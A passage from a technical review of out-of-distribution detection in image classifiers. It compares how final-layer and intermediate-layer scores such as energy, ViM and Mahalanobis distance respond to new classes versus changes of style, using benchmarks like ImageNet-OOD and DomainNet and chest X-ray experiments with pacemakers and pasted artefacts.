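In six of the eight classifiers, the effective rank is close to the number of training classes, as the theory predicts. Garbage and Rock did not collapse, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the variety of images within each class. Yoga is unusual because most of its variance is within classes but lies along very few directions.

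The table gives less support to the claim that collapse stops distances from detecting shift. If it did, detectors should do better on Garbage and Rock, the two datasets without collapse. With Mahalanobis distance, however, the average FPR95 is 30.5% on those two and 19.8% on the six collapsed datasets. Nearest-neighbour distance also does worse on the uncollapsed pair, and energy does about equally badly on both groups. A low effective rank therefore does not predict failure in these results, although two datasets make a weak control group and Rock is unusual in other ways. It has only 1,245 training images, too few to estimate a covariance over 2,048 features well, and its classifier is only 66.5% accurate.

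On Tissue, the three detectors differ as the shrinkage example would suggest. Energy uses only the logits, which mostly depend on the class directions, and does very badly. Nearest-neighbour distance includes the other directions without rescaling them and does better, while Mahalanobis distance rescales them and wrongly flags only 3.65% of ordinary images. The final features must therefore still contain the information about the domain. On Colon, the two distances do about equally well, and energy again does much worse.

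Yang and colleagues' direct measurements are consistent with this. In 28 of 30 splits of the six collapsed datasets, OOD images had on average *more* energy outside the class directions than ordinary images. A detector sensitive to small amounts of energy there could use the difference.

Like other far-OOD tests, these don't isolate covariate shift, because the images also show new classes. Testing the camera example directly would require slides of the same tissue types from a different scanner, ideally with distances measured before the tunnel, inside it, and at the end.

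### A network trained without labels

Yang and colleagues also measured Mahalanobis distance in the final features of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a wide range of images without class labels. They fitted the distance to images from the eight datasets but didn't fine-tune the model on them. The average FPR95 was 1.09% for images from other domains and 81.21% for unseen classes from the same domain. On Colon, unseen tissue types generally had smaller distances than known ones, giving an AUROC of 28.55%.

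Both figures are from the end of the network, so depth alone doesn't make features insensitive to a new kind of image. Whether the last layer keeps information about the domain depends on how the network was trained. A late layer also isn't necessarily good at detecting new classes.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same DINOv2 model on each dataset, using class labels. FPR95 rose from 1.09% to 22.30% for detecting other domains and fell from 81.21% to 68.30% for detecting unseen classes. This supports the claim that training on one domain makes the final features less sensitive to other domains. It is better evidence than the comparison between datasets because the architecture and starting weights stay the same.

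The loss was uneven, however:

| Dataset | FPR95 before fine-tuning | FPR95 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Colon | 0.35% | 0.06% |
| Tissue | below 0.1% | 0.16% |
| EuroSAT | 0.19% | 4.34% |
| Fashion | 0.95% | 4.86% |
| Food | 0.67% | 37.32% |
| Garbage | 0.10% | 29.38% |
| Yoga | 1.70% | 47.56% |
| Rock | 7.20% | 59.78% |

It was small for the four datasets with a uniform sensor or style, where one might expect the network to discard the most, and large for the four collections of ordinary photographs. This may be because many of the OOD images are also ordinary photographs. A picture of a street has much less in common with a microscope slide than with a picture of food, so it may remain easy to detect using the features of a classifier trained on slides, even after those features lose most of their sensitivity.

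### Two repairs

DINOv2 and an ordinary classifier have different strengths, so they can be combined. In their earlier paper, Yang and colleagues first reject any image whose nearest-neighbour distance in DINOv2's features exceeds that of 99% of training images, then run a detector based on the trained classifier on the rest. Averaged over ten datasets, adding this filter to nearest-neighbour distance in a ResNet-50 cut FPR95 for other domains from 25.8% to 2.5% and left it almost unchanged for unseen classes (64.4% and 64.3%). The filter worked much less well on Rock, where FPR95 was still 52.5%, because unusual training images, including a marble countertop, made the threshold too high.

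The 2026 paper instead tries to repair the classifier's own features, so that DINOv2 is not needed after training. The method, called teacher-guided training, works as follows:

1. Pass each training image through DINOv2 and subtract the average feature vector.
2. Remove the directions that separate the class means. What remains, $u_{dom}$, mostly describes variation within classes, such as style and lighting.
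3. Train the classifier on its labels as usual, and also train a small extra network to predict $u_{dom}$ from the classifier's final features.
4. Discard DINOv2 and the extra network.

The loss adds the two goals together, where $h$ is the extra network:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{class} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-\cos(h(z),\,u_{dom}(x))\big]$$

Yang and colleagues report that, for a ResNet-50 with Mahalanobis distance, the average FPR95 fell from 25.55% to 13.94% for other domains and from 70.12% to 59.07% for unseen classes. Averaging their results for the individual datasets gives smaller drops, from 22.5% to 15.6% and from 68.4% to 63.2%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

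Detection improved far more on some datasets than on others. FPR95 for other domains fell from 12.67% to 0.73% on Colon and from 13.69% to 1.80% on EuroSAT, but detection got slightly worse on Garbage and Yoga. Yang and colleagues say that detection improves in proportion to the gain in effective rank, but Yoga's effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47.0 without any improvement in detection with Mahalanobis distance. With the energy score, FPR95 on Fashion rose from 15.78% to 53.68%. When the classifier was itself a DINOv2 model, teacher-guided training lowered the average FPR95 for Mahalanobis distance only from 22.30% to 21.46%, perhaps because the teacher added little.

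These gains show that final features can encode both the class and the domain if training rewards both. More varied training data might have a similar effect without a teacher, since ImageNet classifiers train on many kinds of image and their final-layer scores respond to covariate shift.

### Collapse and new classes

For the common view to be right, late layers must also detect new classes. Researchers disagree about whether neural collapse helps with this, and about what earlier work found. Yang and colleagues cite Haas and colleagues as showing that features close to neural collapse harm detection. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite the same work as showing that collapse improves detection, as do Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*.

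Collapse may help a network detect new classes because tight clusters leave more empty space for them. Harun and colleagues compared layers of a 17-layer VGG network trained on a hundred ImageNet classes. More collapsed layers tended to detect new classes better (a correlation of 0.77), but their features transferred worse to other datasets (−0.60). They therefore propose a network with two feature spaces, a less collapsed one for transfer followed by a strongly collapsed one for detection. However, comparing layers can't separate the effect of collapse from that of depth, because later layers tend to be more collapsed and also differ in other ways.

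Ben Ammar and colleagues followed networks during training instead. As a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the average feature vector of CIFAR-100 or SVHN images became closer to perpendicular to the CIFAR-10 class means. Their detector uses this by measuring what share of a feature vector's length lies in the main directions of the training data:

$$\mathrm{NECO}(x) = \frac{\lVert P\,z(x)\rVert}{\lVert z(x)\rVert}$$

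A low value suggests an OOD image. If OOD features are perpendicular to the class directions, they don't meet the conditions of Yang and colleagues' theorem unless they are also very short, so collapse does not necessarily prevent detection. However, individual OOD images could still lie close to one class or another even if their average doesn't.

Ray found the opposite effect. Adding CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each image's features towards its class mean, improved classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered the average AUROC for detection from 94.83% to 93.66%. This is weak evidence about new classes because the difference is small and the average covers house numbers and noise as well as a set of CIFAR-100 classes chosen to isolate semantic shift. Ray also trained the last stage of the detector on images of house numbers (SVHN).

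Both effects are plausible, and which one dominates may depend on the features the training classes require. A classifier could tell buses from cars by length alone, and it would then place a bicycle, which is short, near the cars. Tighter clusters wouldn't help if the network had already discarded all information about wheels and frames. A classifier with a hundred kinds of vehicle needs many more features, so a new vehicle is more likely to differ from the known ones in at least one of them. This would fit the results from ImageNet and CIFAR, but Yang and colleagues' eight datasets neither support it nor rule it out. With Mahalanobis distance in a ResNet-50, the average FPR95 for unseen classes was 67.7% on the six collapsed datasets and 70.5% on the other two.

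## What final-layer scores respond to

ImageNet classifiers train on many kinds of photograph, unlike the single-domain classifiers that Yang, Kar and colleagues studied. In most tests that separate the two shifts, an ImageNet classifier's final-layer scores detect drawings of familiar classes more easily than photographs of new classes. If late layers mainly detected new classes, the photographs should be easier to detect.

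### Photographs and drawings in DomainNet

In an early test in *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of half the DomainNet classes and tested it on sketches, infographics and quick drawings. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| OOD images | Highest class probability | ODIN | DeConf-C | Mahalanobis, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | 75.1 | 69.9 | 69.8 | 53.6 |
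| Sketches, known classes | 75.5 | 80.7 | 84.5 | 59.5 |
| Sketches, new classes | 81.8 | 85.7 | 89.1 | 60.4 |
| Infographics, known classes | 79.6 | 82.7 | 89.0 | 81.5 |
| Infographics, new classes | 82.1 | 85.3 | 90.9 | 80.9 |
| Quick drawings, known classes | 78.8 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 67.4 |
| Quick drawings, new classes | 80.5 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 66.1 |

The first three detectors use the end of the network. DeConf-C, the paper's own method, trains the network to compute each logit as a ratio $h_i(x)/g(x)$, where $h_i(x)$ is the cosine similarity between the penultimate features and a weight vector for class $i$. It scores an image by the largest $h_i(x)$. The Mahalanobis detector sums distances from all layers with equal weights, so its results are weak evidence about the final layer.

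New classes without a change of style were the hardest to detect, although the highest class probability did almost as badly on sketches of known classes. Within each style, adding a new class made detection only slightly easier for the three final-layer detectors. For DeConf-C, it raised AUROC by 4.6 points on sketches and 0.5 on quick drawings. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary photographs, DeConf-C flagged 83.1% of quick drawings of known classes but only 14.0% of photographs of new classes.

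Quick drawings are a few lines on a blank background, and a classifier trained on photographs probably mislabels many of them. The scores may therefore reflect these errors as much as the change in style. Hsu and colleagues split the classes by index number rather than similarity, so some of the new classes may closely resemble known ones.

### How ImageNet-OOD isolates new classes

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to test for new classes with as little change in appearance as possible. They took images from ImageNet-21K because the usual thousand-class ImageNet is a subset of it, and the same collection process produced both. They then narrowed down the classes in four steps:

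1. Remove the thousand training classes and every class above or below them in WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts behind ImageNet's labels. "Frozen dessert" goes because it includes the training class "ice cream".
2. Remove everything under "organism", where the hierarchy is unreliable. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet doesn't link the two.
3. Remove classes that would raise the same problem as the cat shown to a classifier of dogs and vehicles.
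4. Compare the remaining classes with related training classes by eye and discard any that look alike. A viola is hard to tell from a violin, and nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver.

This left 31,807 images in 637 classes. Because of the second step, the dataset can't show how well a detector would flag a new species, even though ImageNet has hundreds of animal classes.

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. Four detectors use the logits, and five use the penultimate layer. The table gives average AUROC for six of the nine. OpenImage-O, like ImageNet-OOD, contains new classes, but its images come from a different source. In the last column, sketches of known classes count as ID and ImageNet-OOD images count as OOD.

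| Detector | ImageNet-OOD | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD against sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 79.8% | 84.6% | 46.4% |
| Largest logit | 80.5% | 87.9% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 87.6% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 88.9% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 76.0% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3% | 76.0% | 26.3% |

(ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features.)

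Every figure in the last column is below 50%, so a sketch of a familiar object usually scored as more unusual than a photograph of a new one. With nearest-neighbour distance, this happened in about 74% of pairs. The two distances were also the worst of the six at detecting new classes in ordinary photographs.

On ImageNet-OOD, the best of the newer detectors beat the highest class probability by only 0.9 points, compared with 5.5 points on OpenImage-O. Yang and colleagues found that, among the images on which the detectors disagreed most, ViM tended to flag those that resembled textures, and ASH-B, the best detector on OpenImage-O, tended to flag those that resembled text. Some of the progress on earlier benchmarks may therefore have come from detecting appearance.

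Little of even the 0.7-point gain from using the largest logit came from better detection of new classes. In a similar comparison, the largest logit was slightly worse than the highest class probability at separating new classes from ImageNet images that the classifier got right (86.3% against 86.9%), and better only at separating them from ImageNet images it got wrong (61.8% against 54.7%).

### Matched distances, a zoomed ostrich and untrained networks

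Drawings might be easier to detect simply because they are further from the training data. To control for this, Yang and colleagues measured how far each image was from its closest ImageNet image, using a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. They divided ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions, into 100 subsets each, with similar distances within a subset. For each dataset and detector, they then fitted a line,

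$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta \cdot \mathrm{distance}$$

For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval for $\alpha$ was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The two datasets' intervals also did not overlap for ViM or for ReAct, which caps large activations in the penultimate layer. They did overlap when the score was the highest class probability.

The intercept $\alpha$ is the predicted AUROC at a distance of zero, so the difference between intercepts measures the gap at other distances only if the slopes are similar. Matching by distance also depends on the reference network. If its features respond only weakly to style, a painting at the same measured distance as a new-class photograph has changed more than the photograph has.

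Another comparison shows that failed recognition is only part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD images, then counted how many correctly classified images it also rejected.

| Detector | Ordinary ImageNet | Corrupted images | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
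| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

The classifier had labelled all of these images correctly, yet the two distances rejected at least 80% of the ones with a changed appearance.

Yang and colleagues also give the example of an ostrich photograph. At first, the classifier was almost 100% confident, and all the detectors they compared ranked the photograph as more ordinary than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. After they zoomed in on the ostrich, the classifier still gave the right answer with 98% confidence, higher than its confidence on 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD images. But the energy score now ranked the photograph as more ordinary than only 83.7% of them, ViM 61.6% and ReAct 61.4%. This shows that a score can change a lot while the prediction hardly changes, though one hand-picked image can't show how common this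 is.

Finally, they tried seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing about any distribution, so they argue that a good detector should have an AUROC of about 50% on every dataset. The detectors scored about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged blurred images as OOD and tended to rate noisy images and artistic renditions as more ordinary than normal photographs.

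Their standard is debatable for distance-based detectors, which compare new images with the training images even when the network is untrained. An untrained network also passes on some image statistics that blur changes. The result still shows that differences in appearance can reach the final layer without any training. It also supports the design of ImageNet-OOD, because strong low-level differences from ImageNet would probably have shown up in these networks too.

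### A benchmark that grades both shifts

As noted earlier, detectors tested on the graded benchmark in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* did best when the covariate shift was small, which seems to conflict with the results on ImageNet-OOD. To measure the two shifts separately, Long, Zhang and colleagues split CLIP's features into two halves. They multiply a feature vector $f$ of length $l$ by a matrix $W$ that rotates it without losing information:

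$$f_{sem} = (fW)_{1:l/2}, \qquad f_{cov} = (fW)_{l/2+1:l}$$

They learn $W$ from text, where meaning and style are easy to vary independently. Each training step uses a standard phrase, a second phrase with a different object, and a third with a different style. Training pushes $f_{sem}$ to be closer for phrases that differ only in style than for phrases that differ in object, and $f_{cov}$ to do the reverse. Because CLIP represents text and images in the same space, the same $W$ can also split image features.

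The split works fairly well. CLIP classified 67.5% of ImageNet images correctly using only $f_{sem}$, compared with 70.1% using the full features and 7.3% using only $f_{cov}$.

An image's semantic shift is the distance from its $f_{sem}$ to those of nearby ImageNet images, and its covariate shift is the same distance for $f_{cov}$. Long and colleagues sorted 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of each shift, giving 64 subsets. Because ImageNet-21K has a limited range of styles, they also used an image model to generate a second collection in 51 styles, such as papercut and stained glass.

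They then tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points, for each additional level of shift.

| Detector | Semantic, real images | Covariate, real images | Semantic, generated images | Covariate, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
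| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |

On generated images, unlike real ones, larger style changes made detection easier, and Mahalanobis distance responded about as strongly to style as to meaning.

Some of the semantic trend on real images comes from unclear labels. The lowest semantic level includes images labelled "African bush elephant", while "African elephant" is a training class, so a detector that accepts them is arguably right. The negative covariate trend is probably real, because gaps in the data should have made it look more positive. Few images combine a small semantic shift with a large covariate one, and Long and colleagues left out subsets with too few images, so the averages at high covariate levels give more weight to images with large semantic shifts.

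### Why the two results seem to conflict

Yang and colleagues compare a known class in a new style with a new class in the old style, while Long and colleagues test whether a change of style makes a new class easier to detect. Long and colleagues use the same ID images throughout, so their benchmark doesn't measure how a detector scores a familiar object in an unfamiliar style. ImageNet-FS-X, a benchmark from *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), varies the style of both ID and OOD images.

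ImageNet-21K images mostly look like ImageNet images, whereas ImageNet-R consists of sculptures, tattoos, embroidery and other renditions. Long and colleagues suggest that a modest change of style makes the object harder to recognise as new, while an extreme change is unusual enough to be detectable on its own.

An invented example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose the late layer of the bus-and-car classifier has one channel for meaning and one for style, and we measure Euclidean distance from the average bus activation.

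| Image | Meaning | Style | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, ordinary photograph | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Bicycle, faded photograph | 2 | 0.5 | 2.06 |
| Bicycle, paper cut-out | 1 | 5 | 5.10 |
| Bus, paper cut-out | 0 | 5 | 5.00 |

Fading the photograph makes the bicycle harder to detect, as in Long and colleagues' real images, while turning the bicycle into a paper cut-out makes it easier to detect, as in their generated images. The cut-out bus is further from the training data than the photographed bicycle, as in Yang and colleagues' comparison, and the cut-out bicycle is furthest, as in DomainNet.

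The two studies have similar results where they measure nearly the same thing. Using a ResNet-50's highest class probability as the score gave an AUROC of 79.2% on ImageNet-OOD and 79.5% on Long and colleagues' subsets with larger semantic shifts.

### Other covariate shifts

Final-layer scores can detect some covariate shifts better than new classes and others worse. Wang and colleagues applied the energy score to a ResNet-50 and measured an AUROC of 87.0% on ImageNet-R, but only 68.1% on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. New classes from ImageNet-21K came in between, at 79.8% for an easier set and 75.0% for a harder one.

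*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors on covariate shift alone, using a vision transformer. On ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, AUROC ranged from 53.6% to 58.6%. On AI-generated images of ImageNet classes, the best AUROC was 60.5%. On ImageNet-R, AUROC ranged from 63.8% to 87.1%.

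These low figures are not necessarily a failing, since a classifier should label new photographs of familiar classes. But the scores are unreliable for detecting generated images.

### New classes from inside ImageNet

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that ImageNet-OOD may still contain some covariate shift, because its images don't come from the ImageNet test set. They looked for new classes among that set's labelling errors. For example, one picture labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a fish that isn't an ImageNet class. An earlier relabelling project had failed to assign 2,597 of the 50,000 images to any class. Two trained annotators checked each of these, and a third joined when they disagreed. They confirmed that 655 of the images show new classes.

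The new-class images went through the same collection and labelling process as the ID images, so there is little reason to expect them to differ in style. Across eight classifiers, even the best of 21 detectors wrongly accepted between 64.4% and 80.2% of the new-class images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

This fits the idea that covariate shift helps detectors on other benchmarks, but doesn't prove it. The set contains only images that somebody once mistook for a training class, and 54.7% show a close relative of the class they were labeled as. The new classes are therefore unusually similar to known ones, which would make them hard to detect even if covariate shift gave no help elsewhere.

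The results are also more favorable to distances than those on ImageNet-OOD. For six of the eight classifiers, the best detector was a version of Mahalanobis distance that first rescales every feature vector to length 1. The classifiers were mostly newer and trained on much more data than Yang and colleagues' networks, so rescaling may not be the only reason distances did better.

Final features may also lack the information needed to recognise some new classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. They also trained linear classifiers to separate ID from OOD features in four ImageNet networks, but even with labelled examples of both, these couldn't separate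 ImageNet-OOD cleanly.

A linear classifier can miss differences that a nonlinear boundary would find, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the remaining error irreducible for any method based on these features. Mahalanobis distance is itself a nonlinear function of the features.

In their other experiment, they kept only the directions that best separated a given OOD dataset, instead of treating all directions as potentially relevant. This raised Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. The best directions, like Lee and colleagues' layer weights, depend on the OOD images.

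### What "blind to nuisance" can mean

There is one strict sense in which the end of a network ignores some changes. The logits $\ell$ are a linear function of the penultimate features $z$, and *CORE* (2026) points out that they therefore depend on only part of $z$. If a new style adds a vector $\delta$ to the features and $W$ is now the matrix of classifier weights, then

$$W\delta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad W(z+\delta) = Wz$$

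and no score based only on the logits can change. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 final features and 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions have this property. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances include those directions, and so can detect a style that the logits miss.

Two experiments fit this explanation. On ImageNet-R, Gabetni and colleagues measured an AUROC of 86.0% for nearest-neighbour distance and 67.0% for the highest class probability. In *The Effect of Covariate Shift and Network Training on Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mariani, Klomp and colleagues (2023) shrank TinyImageNet and LSUN images in several ways and tested them on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Noisy resizing greatly improved detection with layer-averaged Mahalanobis distance but had much less effect on detection with the highest class probability. This result also confirms that resizing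 noise can inflate the Mahalanobis detector's results, which Tack and colleagues' pixel test could only suggest.

Mariani and colleagues conclude that detectors mostly neglect semantic shift. They base this on the finding that networks better at detecting OOD images of CIFAR-10's own classes were also better at detecting images of new classes. The conclusion doesn't follow, because better training could improve both kinds of detection for different reasons.

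Logits still respond to many changes of style, because training doesn't confine the effects of an unfamiliar style to the directions that $W$ ignores. A sketch of a bus also lacks the colours and textures that normally raise the "bus" logit, so its largest logit may fall even if the network has no feature for "sketch".

A classifier's prediction often stays the same when an image's appearance changes. The zoomed ostrich image kept its predicted label and nearly all of its confidence, but its ViM score changed sharply, even though standard ImageNet training already includes crops at many scales. "Blind to nuisance" therefore describes many of the classifier's decisions reasonably well, but describes its final features poorly.

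Gabetni and colleagues' comparison of layers supports this distinction. They measured how cleanly ImageNet images and shifted images clustered apart in each transformer block. Separation was better in the middle blocks, roughly 3 to 7, than at either end, which doesn't fit the claim that early layers are best for covariate shift.

The late features still contained information about the shift, however, and a detector trained with examples of it could find it almost as well there as in the middle features. When Gabetni and colleagues trained a detector on ordinary images and an unlabelled mixture of ordinary and shifted ones, its average AUROC was 98.2% with features from block 6 and 97.0% with features from block 11, near the output.

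## Chest X-rays with artefacts, pacemakers and an unseen sex

Many changes to a chest X-ray don't affect the diagnosis, which makes X-rays useful for studying covariate shift. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained classifiers on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, and measured Mahalanobis distance after every operation in the network. The best layer for detection depended on what had changed, and distances at the last hidden layer, where detectors commonly measure, performed poorly on nearly every change they tested.

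They call each operation a module, whether it is a convolution, a batch normalisation, a ReLU step (which replaces negative numbers with zero), a residual addition or a pooling step. A ResNet-18 has about 60 modules. After each one, they averaged every channel over the image and computed the distance to the nearest class mean, using a separate covariance matrix for each class.

### Squares and rings

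The first network learned to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung. Anthony and Kamnitsas made the OOD images by pasting a grey square at a random position on each held-out X-ray, covering 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the image. The ID and OOD images therefore differed only in the square, whereas two separately collected datasets could also differ in their patients and machines.

Larger squares were easier to detect, and earlier layers detected them better than later ones, as the common view predicts. AUROC also tended to rise after a ReLU, probably because positive and negative responses can cancel when averaged over the image. For example, an edge-detecting filter might respond with +4 at the left side of a square and −4 at the right side, giving an average of zero. The ReLU removes the −4, so the average changes. Batch normalisation alone can't improve detection this way, since rescaling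 channels leaves Mahalanobis distance unchanged.

With a white ring in place of the square, AUROC peaked at a different depth. The ring differs from the square in brightness as well as shape, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two moved the peak. Even so, the best layer differed between two artefacts that are both simple additions and don't affect the diagnosis.

This is a problem for Lee and colleagues' weighted sum of distances. The weights that worked best for one artefact made the other harder to detect. Suppose squares raise an early layer's score by two standard deviations and don't affect a late layer's score, while rings do the reverse, and the two scores are independent and Gaussian. Putting all the weight on the early layer gives an AUROC of 92% for squares and 50% for rings. Equal weights give 84% for both, and no choice of weights gives 92% for both. Since nobody can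 predict which artefacts will appear in a hospital's scans, Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest that searching for optimal weights may be a mistake.

### Pacemakers and women's X-rays

CheXpert's label for "support devices" doesn't separate pacemakers from catheters and other lines, so Anthony and Kamnitsas relabelled half of the frontal X-rays by hand. They trained networks to recognise pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) using only X-rays without devices, and tested them on patients with pacemakers. In a second task, they trained on men's X-rays and tested on women's, again without devices. In their 2024 survey, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Hong, Yue and colleagues count unfamiliar implants and patient groups as changes of cohort, separate from a new disease.

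The table gives AUROC for ResNet-18.

| Score | Pacemakers | Unseen sex |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Mahalanobis, equal-weight sum of layers | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| The same sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Mahalanobis, best single module | 75.1% (module 51) | 72.2% (module 44) |

The figures for the best module are upper bounds, because Anthony and Kamnitsas used the OOD images to find it. Even so, the gap of 17 or 18 points between that module and the last hidden layer is large. Someone who tested Mahalanobis distance only at that layer would conclude that it was no better than the classifier's confidence.

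These results don't fit the simple rule about early and late layers. Pacemakers and women's anatomy both count as covariate shift because neither adds a diagnosis, yet both were easiest to detect fairly deep in the network, at module 44 in the third of its four stages and module 51 in the last.

The size and complexity of the changed pattern probably matter as well as the kind of shift. A pacemaker, a small metal case with thin wires, adds bright edges to an X-ray, but ribs produce bright edges too, so the average response of an early edge filter may hardly change. A later layer that combines edges into shapes could respond to the device. Women's X-rays differ from men's in subtler ways, spread over much of the chest. This explanation is untested, since the synthetic experiments varied size but not complexity, and used a network trained on different diagnoses. Patients with pacemakers also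 tend to be older and to have heart disease, so the distance may reflect those differences as well as the device.

The best depth for detection also depends on the network. In ResNet-18, detection peaked at an earlier layer for the unseen sex than for pacemakers, but in VGG-16 it peaked after module 40 for pacemakers (76.4%) and after module 43 for the unseen sex (76.3%).

### A separate detector for each depth

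Instead of looking for one good sum, Anthony and Kamnitsas built several detectors. Their multi-branch Mahalanobis detector divides the network into four branches at the points where it reduces the size of the grid. It works as follows:

1. After each module $\ell$, compute the Mahalanobis distance $D_\ell(x)$.
2. Subtract the mean $m_\ell$ of the distances for the training images and divide by their standard deviation $s_\ell$.
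3. Add up the results within each branch.
4. Compare each branch's total with its own threshold, and flag the image if any branch exceeds it.

For branch $b$ with modules $L_b$, the score is

$$S_b(x) = \sum_{\ell\in L_b}\frac{D_\ell(x)-m_\ell}{s_\ell}$$

The second step prevents a layer with large distances from dominating the total. Differences in scale may also explain why dropping the last hidden layer helped the plain sum so much. If that layer's distances were much larger than the others, they would have outweighed more useful ones.

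Separate thresholds on the branch scores can catch more artefacts than a single threshold on their sum when an artefact affects only one branch. As an invented example, suppose the four scores are independent and Gaussian, and an artefact raises one of them by two standard deviations. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a detector using only the affected branch catches 64% of the artefacts. Four separate detectors with a combined false-alarm rate of 5% catch 43%, and a single threshold on the sum catches 26%. The sum does better if the artefact raises all four scores by one standard deviation, catching 64% compared with 37% for the separate detectors.

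On real X-rays, a well-chosen branch did about as well as the best single module, and sometimes slightly better. When the branches used only the distances after ReLU steps, AUROC for pacemakers in ResNet-18 rose with each branch, from 63.6% in the first to 76.2% in the fourth. For the unseen sex, with Lee and colleagues' input perturbation added, it rose from 64.9% to 72.1% in the third branch, then fell to 71.4% in the fourth. Because the third and fourth branches were almost equally good for the unseen sex, the evidence that the two shifts are best detected at different depths is weaker here than with squares and rings.

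Anthony and Kamnitsas tested all four detectors together with the network trained on men's X-rays, trying to detect both shifts at once. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of OOD images flagged and the share of ID images accepted, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | Both tasks | Unseen sex | Pacemakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum, without last hidden layer | 67.64% | 64.63% | 70.37% |
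| Sum with fitted weights | 68.14% | 64.89% | 70.90% |
| Multi-branch, four thresholds | 71.40% | 67.26% | 75.16% |

They found the four thresholds by a grid search on these same OOD tasks, and describe the result as a theoretical upper bound. The weights were also fitted using OOD data, so both methods benefited from it, but neither figure predicts performance on an unanticipated artefact. A hospital could set each threshold using only ordinary X-rays, as in the invented example, but would probably lose some of the 3.26-point advantage. Even at the upper bound, the average error is nearly 29%.

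### Rulers, ink and brightness

The same group later tested two other artefacts, rulers in photographs of skin lesions and written annotations on breast ultrasound images (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*). Because of their earlier results, they measured Mahalanobis distance near the input, at module 5. With a ResNet-18, AUROC was 76.9% for rulers and 77.1% for annotations, compared with 49.3% and 55.8% for the highest class probability. The first branch of the multi-branch detector did slightly better, at 80.7% and 77.4%. Early layers can therefore detect such artefacts, though the paper reports no comparison with deeper ones.

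How well an artefact is detected also depends on the features the classifier has learned to use. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) pasted squares covering 1% of the image onto CheXpert X-rays and varied their brightness. The classifier was trained to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on an X-ray. At the best layer for Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was on average 6.31% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the heart in every training image and trained new networks, the pattern reversed, with AUROC 4.28% lower for the brightest squares. The squares' shape and size stayed the same throughout, so neither can explain the reversal.

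Real artefacts gave a similar result. In a classifier of skin lesions, which are mostly reddish, AUROC for Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Anthony, Liang and colleagues attribute this to directions in which the training features vary a lot, which Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to. In features from an early block, these directions also tended to encode the artefact's colour (a rank correlation of 0.47). Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap between colours for several detectors.

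Using several depths did not solve this problem. Averaged over ink and colour charts, the multi-branch detector's AUROC was 7.6 points lower for colours unlike the lesion's than for similar colours. With ordinary Mahalanobis distance, it was 7.3 points lower.

### New scanners and new tumours

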